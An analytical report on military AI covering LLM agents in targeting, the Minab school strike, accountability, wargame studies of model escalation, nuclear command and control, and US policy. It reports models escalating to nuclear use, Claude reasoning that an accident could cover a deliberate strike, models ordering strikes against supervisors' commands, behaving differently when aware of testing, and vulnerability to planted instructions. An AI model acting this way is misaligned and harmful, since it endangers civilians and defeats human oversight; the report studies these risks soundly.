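Sahoo wants to restore human control when it slips. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, doubts that this is possible for some uses. A philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, she is concerned with agents that combine battlefield data, analyse intelligence and help manage a battle. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

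1. Agents built on language models take the initiative. They decide which sensors to use, when they have enough evidence and when to ask a person.
2. They also interpret. They reconcile conflicting reports, turn a commander's order into smaller goals, and revise those goals as the situation and their memory change.
3. These abilities are what make the agents useful, so an armed force cannot remove them and keep the benefit.
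4. The combining and analysis of data largely determine which target a force strikes.
5. For a strike to involve human judgement, some person's judgement must help to explain and justify the outcome.
6. If an agent combines and analyses the data, no person's judgement does this in any substantial way.

She concludes that these agents cannot meet the requirement for human judgement in most proposals for governing military AI, and so should not be used in those parts of lethal operations. Other military agents may be compatible with human control.

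In one of her examples, a commander tells the agent that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks it to find out which. The agent might find a little blue, matching the hostage's clothing, in footage from three cameras and name a truck. The commander never chose the cameras or decided how much a patch of blue should count.

One objection is that a person still approves the strike. Davidovic replies by comparing that person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer passed on the evidence against him but left out his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake. Davidovic also argues that nobody could supervise so many steps live at that speed without another AI, which would have to interpret the data too. She thinks the judgement that developers and testers exercise beforehand is too remote from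 the outcome if the agent keeps changing its goals.

The prosecutor comparison is persuasive when a reviewer's approval is based on a machine's summary, but less so when the reviewer can open the original evidence, as a good prosecutor would. Engineers can also write fixed rules that the language model cannot reinterpret, such as refusing any target without a recent satellite image. Davidovic herself recommends such guardrails, which would leave the agent less initiative than she assumes in her argument.

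The claim that no person's judgement explains the result also needs more support. In early reports, operators of Israel's Lavender system had only seconds to review each target. Kahn and colleagues think that account is probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, a human decision made long before any particular strike explains much of the outcome. Lavender may differ from the agents that concern Davidovic, but commanders could set limits on uncertainty for those agents too.

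Davidovic's argument is therefore strongest against a system that has wide discretion and a hurried person approving its output. She concedes that it is unclear how far armed forces have moved towards such systems, and finds no public evidence that Anduril's Lattice has a language-model agent at its core. Two months after her April paper, the Department of Defense launched Agent Network, whose agents scan intelligence and propose options. Davidovic thinks a ban is unrealistic. She wants governments to stop treating a nominal sign-off, which she calls "little more than window-dressing", as a safeguard, and to test these agents much more thoroughly.

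### The strike on Minab

Defenders of military AI can reply that people make terrible mistakes without it, as the crew of the Vincennes did, and that software could catch some of these mistakes. The most important recent case supports part of this argument, though not all of the facts are known.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission said that an American strike with two cruise missiles killed 157 people there, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other death counts range from 156 to at least 168. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. An unnamed US official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary American assessment also found the United States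 at fault.

The school stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, showed that the building had been inside the compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. According to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, the United States still classified the building as a naval facility, and an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but the analyst's note went unseen because the military's systems did not share information.

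American forces were also using the Maven Smart System that day. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and the Pentagon has not said. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame. It described Claude, then part of the targeting software, as helping to identify points of interest without creating targets directly. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. That was his own assessment, and it does not show how much the software influenced that person.

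Outdated records are part of the explanation for Minab, but AI's role remains unresolved because the Pentagon has not published its findings. The software may also have contributed, because a system that combines old records with new data can make an old mistake look current. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports critics' claim that overreliance on AI caused targeting errors and unnecessary civilian deaths in the war. The Pentagon's findings on Minab could show what the software recommended and how closely anyone checked it.

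Spending ten minutes on a review instead of one would not have helped if reviewers saw only the same outdated database entry. Semafor points out that people who relied on old records, and did not compare satellite photos from different years, would probably not have questioned the site's military label. Reviewers needed newer sources, which were available. Satellite images showed the new wall and a separate entrance, and the school had its own website.

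AI could help with this kind of check by comparing old and new images of every proposed target, searching for public signs of a school or hospital, and blocking any target whose record is several years old. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Such checks are worth having, especially if they use different data from the software that proposed the target, because a checker that relies on the same outdated record will repeat the mistake. Reviewers may also become less careful once they know that a program has already checked a target.

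Better checks would not fully answer Davidovic, because they could reduce wrongful deaths while leaving people with less influence over each strike. Someone who values human judgement mainly for safety should accept that trade-off if the evidence supports it, but someone who values it because a person must be able to answer for a killing has reason to refuse.

### Who is accountable?

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever software they use. Deciding which person should answer for a mistake is harder. Davidovic argues that agents make this harder still, because people cannot easily see how a language model interpreted its instructions, and because its memory may lead it to treat two apparently identical situations differently. An investigator may then not know whether the agent made an error or had information that the operator lacked.

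The last person to handle a decision is the easiest to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. In the review example, each of the twenty reviewers approved about twenty wrong targets in a shift. But the commander who gave them 58 seconds per target could have worked out beforehand that they would miss many errors. The commander should answer for the pace and the staffing, and a reviewer should answer for ignoring an on-screen warning.

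Sahoo divides responsibility more widely, among developers, the agencies that buy systems, commanders, national regulators and international bodies. This is fair, since a commander can't be expected to find a flaw that a developer concealed. But if they all share responsibility, each can blame the others. Before fielding an agent, an armed force would need to name the person responsible for the agent's error rate, its data and the number of targets it may nominate. The force would also need to keep logs so that people can find out what went wrong.

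In the Minab case, the American investigation was to include interviews with planners, commanders and those who carried out the strike. Amnesty International argues that US forces failed to take feasible precautions, and it wants those who planned and carried out the attack held to account. More than 120 days after the strike, the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings, although an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date in October, but the Pentagon had not announced one by the 23rd.

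## Do AI advisers and agents make escalation more likely?

The strike on Minab happened in a war that had already begun. In a crisis that leaders still hope to contain, a bad recommendation can also provoke the other side into hitting back harder. Escalation is a rise in a conflict's intensity or scope, whether or not anyone intends it. AI could contribute in three ways. A model that advises leaders might recommend harsher action than people would. Two sides' automated systems might react to each other faster than leaders can intervene. And AI might produce a false warning that misleads the people who control nuclear weapons. Researchers have tested the advice of many models in simulated crises, but they have much less evidence about fast automated reactions and false warnings.

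### The first wargames with language models

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put language models in charge of eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, with a single model playing all eight nations in each run. The nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Runs began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyber attack, and they repeated each set-up ten times. They scored every action, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

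All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly and unpredictably. The nations in the game tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated most, but it had not had the training on human ratings that makes commercial models more careful, so its result is a poor guide to what a defence ministry would buy. No people played the game, so the results could not show whether the models were more prone to escalate than human leaders.

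*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models in a wargame. The experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president whose carrier group faced Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. In the second half of the game, a new American AI weapon misfired and killed some of the Chinese crews. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, 80 times in each configuration, each time simulating a whole team of advisers.

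The models and the experts chose about half of the 21 possible actions equally often. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to use the AI weapon for targeting, but all three models were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon. The result was therefore mixed, though later writers, including some who ran the experiments described below, have cited it as showing that models are more aggressive than people.

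Telling the simulated advisers that they were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' behaviour. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In the best-known recent experiment, Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that took the more escalatory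 action gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the area of fighting. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which is aimed at the enemy's homeland. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

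GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the situation. It was cautious in games without a deadline, seldom using nuclear weapons and losing every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won three-quarters of its matches. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns, then on the 19th ordered a large nuclear campaign that it described as "controlled". A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have judged the model safe. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, and other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

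Payne gives the 95 per cent figure that made headlines for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and also for games in which at least one side used a tactical weapon. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), however, applied it to threats. A critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model used tactical weapons or worse in at most 11 per cent of its actions. Both figures can be right, because an average game contained about 31 actions. If each action had an independent 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 96 per cent of games that long would include at least one (1 − 0.9³¹). The share of games matters more to a government, since even one strike would be a disaster, but it does not mean that the models used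 nuclear weapons whenever they could.

The critique focuses mainly on a rule about accidents. Once a side took nuclear-level actions, each action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. Accidents never made an action milder. They happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, as Payne also reports, while Gemini chose the third deliberately.

This criticism is fair, and it rules out using the experiment to estimate how often models would start a nuclear war. The scoring, unlike the accidents, might explain why no model made a concession in 21 games. A side that conceded lost territory and gained nothing, whereas a real government that backs down may save its cities.

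### The same models in other tests

Six months later, a much larger test produced less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) presented eight models with 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and asked them to recommend a course of action from a short menu. It varied the wording and the country that the model was advising, and repeated each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

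*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found almost the opposite that same month. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version of the game, and DeepSeek V3.2 in at least 83 per cent. Jensen and colleagues had tested both models and found that they hardly ever recommended nuclear use.

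The difference probably comes from the rules. In Touchent's game, launching guaranteed victory, the opponent could not retaliate, and the prompt never mentioned civilians, so a model that launched was playing the game correctly. But the rules do not explain everything, because Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of English runs when its side was losing and never when it was level or ahead.

Small changes in the prompt also had large effects. Touchent ran every scenario 30 times in each of four languages. When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones, where its reasoning often mentioned the moral cost of a strike. When the model's side was far ahead, it launched in 40 per cent of English runs. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to reason only in English raised this to 93 per cent, while an instruction to reason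 in Japanese gave 37 per cent. Five of the nine models launched nearly every time in any language.

Wording can also make a model more restrained. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter reran part of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model from the French company Mistral. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. Making its output less random cut the score by up to 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

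Ten runs per setting with one model are not enough to support that conclusion. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the nations still achieved their goals, and a nation can always keep its escalation score low by giving in. The result is also a reason for concern, because if one sentence can halve a model's escalation, a careless sentence from a staff officer could raise it, and so could one that an opponent planted in a document the model reads.

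A model's advice may change even when the question is worded identically. In Jensen and colleagues' test, all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model's recommendations included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Two officers who put the same question to the same software could therefore bring their commander very different advice, each believing it to be definitive.

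### From games to real crises

Most of these experiments had no human players, so they cannot show whether models are harsher than people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), an exception, compared six models with groups of American graduate students in four simulated crises, including one over Greenland. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of decisions in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. All six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round. The students escalated too and fell in the middle of the range, with some models harsher and others milder.

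The models mostly explained their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, even as those choices grew more severe. An official who reads the explanation could think the advice is milder than it is. But the human participants were students in a classroom exercise, who may decide differently from a cabinet, and the researchers compared only 45 decisions in the second round.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that games between models provide evidence about models and very little about how human leaders would behave. It also suggests that models escalate because of their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Their private doubts seldom reach the training data. This explanation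 is plausible and would also explain why the models had learned so little about how to lose, but nobody has tested it by changing a model's training data.

It is also unclear whether the models treat the scenarios as real. Rivera and colleagues told them that their actions would have real consequences. Touchent described the task as an academic game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The game framing prevented refusals that might have been a safeguard in a real crisis. However, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail far less often when it wrote that it was being tested, so a model could also behave better in a game than in a real crisis.

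The lack of a suitable answer also explained part of the apparent hostility of two models in Jensen and colleagues' questions on arms control. The models refused to cooperate about 70 per cent of the time. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample, the models picked it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

None of these experiments gave a model's advice to the people in charge and then observed what they did, which is the largest gap in the evidence. An official can ignore a harsh recommendation, or may already favour something harsher.

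A better experiment would randomly assign teams of officers and officials to work with an AI adviser, a human adviser or no adviser, and compare their final decisions. Restraint would have to succeed sometimes in the scenario, and any accidents should be able to make an action milder as well as more severe. Researchers would need to test the system a ministry actually uses, with the ministry's own instructions and documents, and repeat the tests many times in the languages its staff use.

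Such an experiment would be expensive. Suppose that 10 per cent of teams without AI threatened a nuclear strike and that AI advice doubled this to 20 per cent. Researchers would need about 200 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Lamparth and colleagues had 48 teams in total. Researchers would need fewer teams if they graded the severity of escalation, and a defence ministry could collect much of the data in exercises it already runs.

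### When two automated systems react to each other

Suppose both navies in the strait now use agents that can launch drones and move patrol boats. One agent sends a drone to look at a silent freighter. The other navy's agent treats the drone as a threat to a nearby warship and moves a patrol boat towards it, and the first agent sends a boat of its own. If each response takes 20 seconds, the agents will have made nine moves in the three minutes an officer needs to work out what the first alert meant. Each move may be within the limits that the agent's own navy approved.

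Payne's games are the closest experimental evidence on interactions between opposing AI agents, and they suggest the outcome depends on which systems meet. When Claude played itself, the game turned nuclear on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. When GPT-5.2 played itself, 40 turns passed without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. With only one game of each kind, this is weak evidence. Still, a navy could not learn how its agent would behave in a crisis by testing that agent alone, and it is unlikely to have a copy of the other side's agent to test it against.

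The accident rule is more informative about how opponents misread each other than about the models' own intentions. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, while its opponent saw what looked like a deliberate attack. Some models tried to exploit the confusion, and in one case Claude reasoned that its accidental escalation could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move. In a real crisis, a malfunctioning drone would create the same uncertainty about whether an attack was intended.

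Payne did not test the effect of speed. Both sides' moves took effect together on each turn, so neither side gained anything by answering faster, and no human leader was trying to intervene. The best-known real example of a fast automated spiral is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour as automated traders reacted to one another. An automatic five-second pause in a major futures market helped stop the fall, but rival navies have no exchange that can pause both of their systems at once.

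### AI in nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control is the system of sensors, communications, procedures and people through which a government detects an attack, decides how to respond and sends orders to its nuclear forces. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a leader makes that decision at the end of a process, and AI could be used at any earlier stage.

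AI could be used first in early warning, where software would classify signals from satellites and radars as missiles or harmless events. Next, in intelligence fusion, a program would combine evidence of a possible launch with other reports, such as submarines leaving port or intercepted orders, and estimate whether an attack was under way. In planning, a model could draft response options and predict how the enemy would react to each. Finally, software could transmit the launch order or, if a government allowed it, give the order itself.

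A rule that a human must authorise a launch covers only this last step. A president might have ten minutes to decide and no way to inspect a satellite signal personally. If software had classified the signal, judged it to be an attack and drafted three responses, the president would still be authorising the launch, but would be relying on an assessment that no person had independently checked. Automation bias would make that assessment harder to reject.

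*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which some of the 12 models tested ordered nuclear strikes in a simulation, even against their supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not eliminate this behaviour.

Fujimoto and Benz also show how AI could affect nuclear decisions indirectly. A 2022 US Department of Defense strategy aims to connect sensors and commanders across all the services, using AI to organise and analyse the data. One of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control into that network. A model the department had approved for conventional war could then influence what nuclear commanders see, even if nobody had chosen to put AI into the nuclear system.

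In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report a malfunction, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles and partly because ground radar had detected nothing. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. If one program had merged the satellite and radar data into a single confident assessment, Petrov might not have noticed the conflict between them.

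Greater accuracy would help less than expected because real nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm every ten years and a real attack comes once in a thousand years. Of every 101 alarms, 100 would be false. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, 10 out of every 11 alarms would still be false. Yet most officers would never see a false alarm in their careers, so they would have less experience to make them doubt an alarm.

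Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that AI in these systems could make false alarms more likely, open new routes for hackers and push leaders to approve a response before they understand the situation. These fears are reasonable, but Garcia doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. These systems are among governments' most secret, so the public evidence is mostly old accidents and reasoning about how AI might change them.

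### Could AI make a crisis safer?

AI might also prevent escalation. Governments have often blundered in crises because they misread the other side or had too little time to think. A tool that correctly recognised a troop movement as an exercise could stop a needless mobilisation. A warning system that took two minutes instead of ten to assess a possible launch would give a president eight more minutes to decide.

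Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) expect AI to improve governments' understanding of events and think it could allow better diplomacy. Their OpenAI paper, *AI and International Security*, is based partly on interviews with senior national security figures, who also warned that AI could shorten the time for decisions. OpenAI sells its models to the US government, so it has an interest in the hopeful view, but the paper stresses how uncertain the effects are.

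The procedures around the software determine whether a leader gets those eight minutes. Staff could use them to call the other government or check the satellite data against radar. Or they could bring the deadline forward because the enemy's software has become faster too, much as a targeting headquarters can use the time it saves to strike more targets.

Better information can also be dangerous. Nuclear-armed states feel safer if some of their weapons would survive a surprise attack, and many rely on submarines because they are so hard to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI compressing a century of progress in undersea sensing into a decade. If a country could suddenly locate its rival's submarines, the rival would have a new reason to fire first in a crisis. Information about what an opponent intends is therefore much more likely to calm a crisis than information about where its weapons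 are.

The LessWrong critique suggests using AI only as a check or veto on human decisions to escalate. Such a system could not start a war by itself, but it might weaken deterrence, because an opponent that learned to trigger the veto with false data could attack and block retaliation. A system that could only prompt leaders to review their decision would avoid this problem if they had time to do so.

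## What must be shown before a system is fielded, and who checks?

A navy has to find out how an agent would behave in a crisis before deploying it. It usually does this through test and evaluation, the formal checks of whether a system works and is safe enough to field. The amount of testing American rules require depends heavily on whether the system counts as a weapon, and most AI agents don't count as weapons.

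The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, signed by President Biden, was the main policy on AI in national security from October 2024. President Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Hegseth had already ordered his department in January to buy and field AI faster, and his orders affect an agent from the day a buyer starts to negotiate for it.

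### The contract

Suppose the US Navy wants to buy the strait agent from a commercial developer. Under Hegseth's January memorandum, the contract must allow "any lawful use" of the model, so the developer cannot rule out particular missions. NSPM-11 also requires that no company be able to disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate NSPM-11's policies, but can make exceptions for up to a year.

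The bar on vendor control makes sense for safety as well as for military reasons. A developer that can switch off the agent during a confrontation has power over the outcome, and so does anyone who breaks into the developer's systems. A developer that can alter the model without telling the navy can also invalidate the navy's test results. But developers sometimes need to act fast, for instance when they discover that a model obeys instructions hidden in documents. If the navy takes three weeks to approve the repair, its agent will have the fault for three weeks. It is also unclear whether the bar covers refusals that a developer has trained into a model, such as declining to help plan a strike on a hospital, since these also prevent the model's use in a sense.

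Security rules apply at this stage too. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy, requires the Department of Defense to write a cybersecurity framework for the AI it buys. A first status report to Congress was due in mid-June 2026, and a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Binders won't stop bullets*, notes that the deadline has passed. The department's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* also gives general guidance for AI systems from acquisition to disposal.

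The navy would be under pressure to finish all this quickly to meet Hegseth's 30-day deadline for fielding new commercial models. He also ordered that a board be able to waive requirements that do not come from statute, so the navy could in principle ask it to drop a test that would take too long.

### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

NSM-25 left most of the detail to the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework prohibited some uses of AI and classed others as "high-impact" if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks, for example to safety or national security. The strait agent would almost certainly have counted as high-impact, since its assessment of a ship could bring two navies into contact.

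Before using the agent, the navy would have had to write down the agent's purpose, its expected benefits and the ways it might fail, and show that it suited the task better than the alternatives. The navy would also have had to check the data, train the operators, guard against automation bias and test the agent in a realistic setting. It could have used the agent only if the tests confirmed that the agent worked and that its risks were under control.

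| | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine, including taking people out of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Testing | Realistic tests before any high-impact use, and no use if the system fails | "Rigorous" testing of all systems, by standard methods that officials were to draft within 120 days |
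| Independent review | By somebody outside the development team, where practicable | Not specified |
| Accountability | An AI officer and a governance board in each agency, yearly inventories and a public count of waivers | Commanders and heads of agencies |
| Vendors' control | No comparable bar | No company may be able to disable a system that forces depend on |
| Exceptions | An agency's AI officer could waive a safety practice for a year at a time | An agency may keep a company that breaks the policy for up to a year |

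The change in priorities is clearest in what requires a waiver. Officials needed one to skip a safety practice under the old framework, while NSPM-11 requires an agency to get one to keep working with a company that resists the government's terms.

Some of the old White House framework's prohibitions would have applied directly to cases like Minab and the CIA's AI-written report. The framework barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight, and from circulating an intelligence report based solely on AI output without a clear warning to readers. It was still in force when the CIA announced its first AI-generated report in April 2026, so that report should have carried a warning if it was based solely on AI output.

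The public text of NSPM-11 contains neither rule and does not mention nuclear weapons. Some of these limits may return in a classified annex or in a new governance policy for national security systems, both due within 90 days. The prohibitions in the public text add less than they seem to, because a ban on "unlawful surveillance" covers only what the law already forbids.

NSPM-11 includes a useful requirement that the framework did not, which is that AI systems be "steerable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which is close to a definition of alignment. An agency that took the requirement seriously would have to test for misalignment separately from unreliability, as CNAS urges. However, there is no accepted way to measure steerability in a language model, and the memorandum does not set a pass mark.

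The administration's explanation, given in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), is that NSM-25 burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left forces dangerously dependent on single vendors. The complaint about burden has some basis, since the framework's list of practices is long and every item takes staff time. But NSM-25 told officials to encourage competition and make it easier for new companies to win contracts, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint about vendors. The military did come to rely on one vendor, though the memorandum did not require it to.

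Outside experts disagree about how to interpret the change. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a turn towards caution. They are comparing the memorandum with different earlier policies. NSPM-11 is more cautious than Trump's 2025 orders, which directed officials to dismantle Biden's AI rules, but it contains far fewer specific duties than the framework it replaced.

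In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials compare the Trump and Biden memoranda. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw policy on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, finds more continuity than change, especially in the principle that commanders answer for how they use AI, but he doubts whether people will trust the Trump White House to apply it. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, points out that the Biden approach relied on a civilian standards body for voluntary tests of the newest models, whereas Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, brings testing inside the national security agencies. Those agencies know the missions better, but they also have an interest in approving the systems because they want to use them.

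### If the agent is a weapon

Weapons have stricter rules. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding. They must verify that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must also stay within the time and area its operators intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request instructions. Tests must include an enemy who adapts and tries to defeat the weapon. The weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, mission or expected targets change substantially.

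The directive also requires lawyers to review each weapon, and each modification, against domestic and international law. The United States has not ratified the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, but Article 36 of that protocol places a similar duty on many other countries. A lawyer who reviews a missile can ask how it recognises its target. For an agent, the answer depends on its tools, instructions and memory, so a favourable review of one configuration is little evidence that another would pass.

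None of this would apply to the strait agent, because Directive 3000.09 does not cover unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. It also does not cover the Army's planned hacking agents. If the navy connected the strait agent to an armed drone but had an officer select each target, the combination would count as semi-autonomous, even if the agent found, identified and ranked the targets. It would need testing and a legal review, but it would need senior approval only if the agent could select and engage targets by itself. Even then, some systems are exempt, such as supervised ones that defend a crewed ship against incoming missiles.

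CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this boundary is out of date, because the software that merges sensor data and selects targets now matters as much as the drone that delivers the explosive. It recommends that the department treat such software as a weapon system in its own right. This would close the largest gap in the directive, and it fits the evidence that an agent's shortlist shapes what a commander decides. But targeting software changes often, and if three of the department's most senior officials had to review each important update, they would either delay it or approve it without much thought. A practical version would reserve senior approval for new functions and leave routine updates to a standing test team.

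NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days to revise the directive, until 3 September 2026. The department does not appear to have published a new version. Horowitz thinks an update makes sense because the technology has changed so fast, but notes that its value depends on its content. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls for tighter definitions, because people use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "agentic" interchangeably.

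Senator Ruben Gallego worried about the deadline. In a letter to the department, Gallego (2026) asked how the revised policy would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations from causing friendly-fire incidents. He warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause an accident, because an accident could lead a host country to close its bases or airspace to American forces. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the existing process works. The department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

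### What Congress has required

Directive 3000.09 is the department's own policy, so the department can rewrite it. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, and Hegseth's board may be able to waive other parts. Only Congress can impose a requirement that the department cannot remove.

The 2026 defence authorisation act includes several AI provisions. Section 1533 orders the defence department to form a team from across its offices to assess AI models and develop common standards for them. Section 1535 sets up a steering committee to prepare for systems more advanced than today's. Section 6603 covers how the intelligence agencies develop and use AI. These provisions mostly create bodies and processes, and they do not specify a test that an agent must pass before the navy can use it.

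A Senate committee went further in June 2026, in its draft of the 2027 act. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the draft would write the senior reviews into law and specify what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means, a phrase the department has never clearly defined. Operators would need to have fail-safe manual control and a way to intervene, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon and create a repository of failures and near misses.

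The repository may be the most valuable of these ideas, because testers learn a lot from near misses, and currently one service may never hear of another's. Yet the same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. The House committee's version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon, and Liang described the Senate text's path through Congress as uncertain.

### Who does the checking

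A rule has little effect if nobody has time to apply it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on the division that promotes responsible AI in the Department of Defense. By February, the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible-AI plan by April, four years after adopting it. A working council meant to coordinate the effort did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

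Officials told the GAO that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). That is a fair explanation, but it also shows how small the office was. It had three people while other staff were building tens of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil. The GAO recommended that the department deal with the staff shortage and give the council a formal charter.

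The department's independent weapons testers face a similar problem. The Senate draft would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for confirming that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, but Liang reports that the department's budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds.

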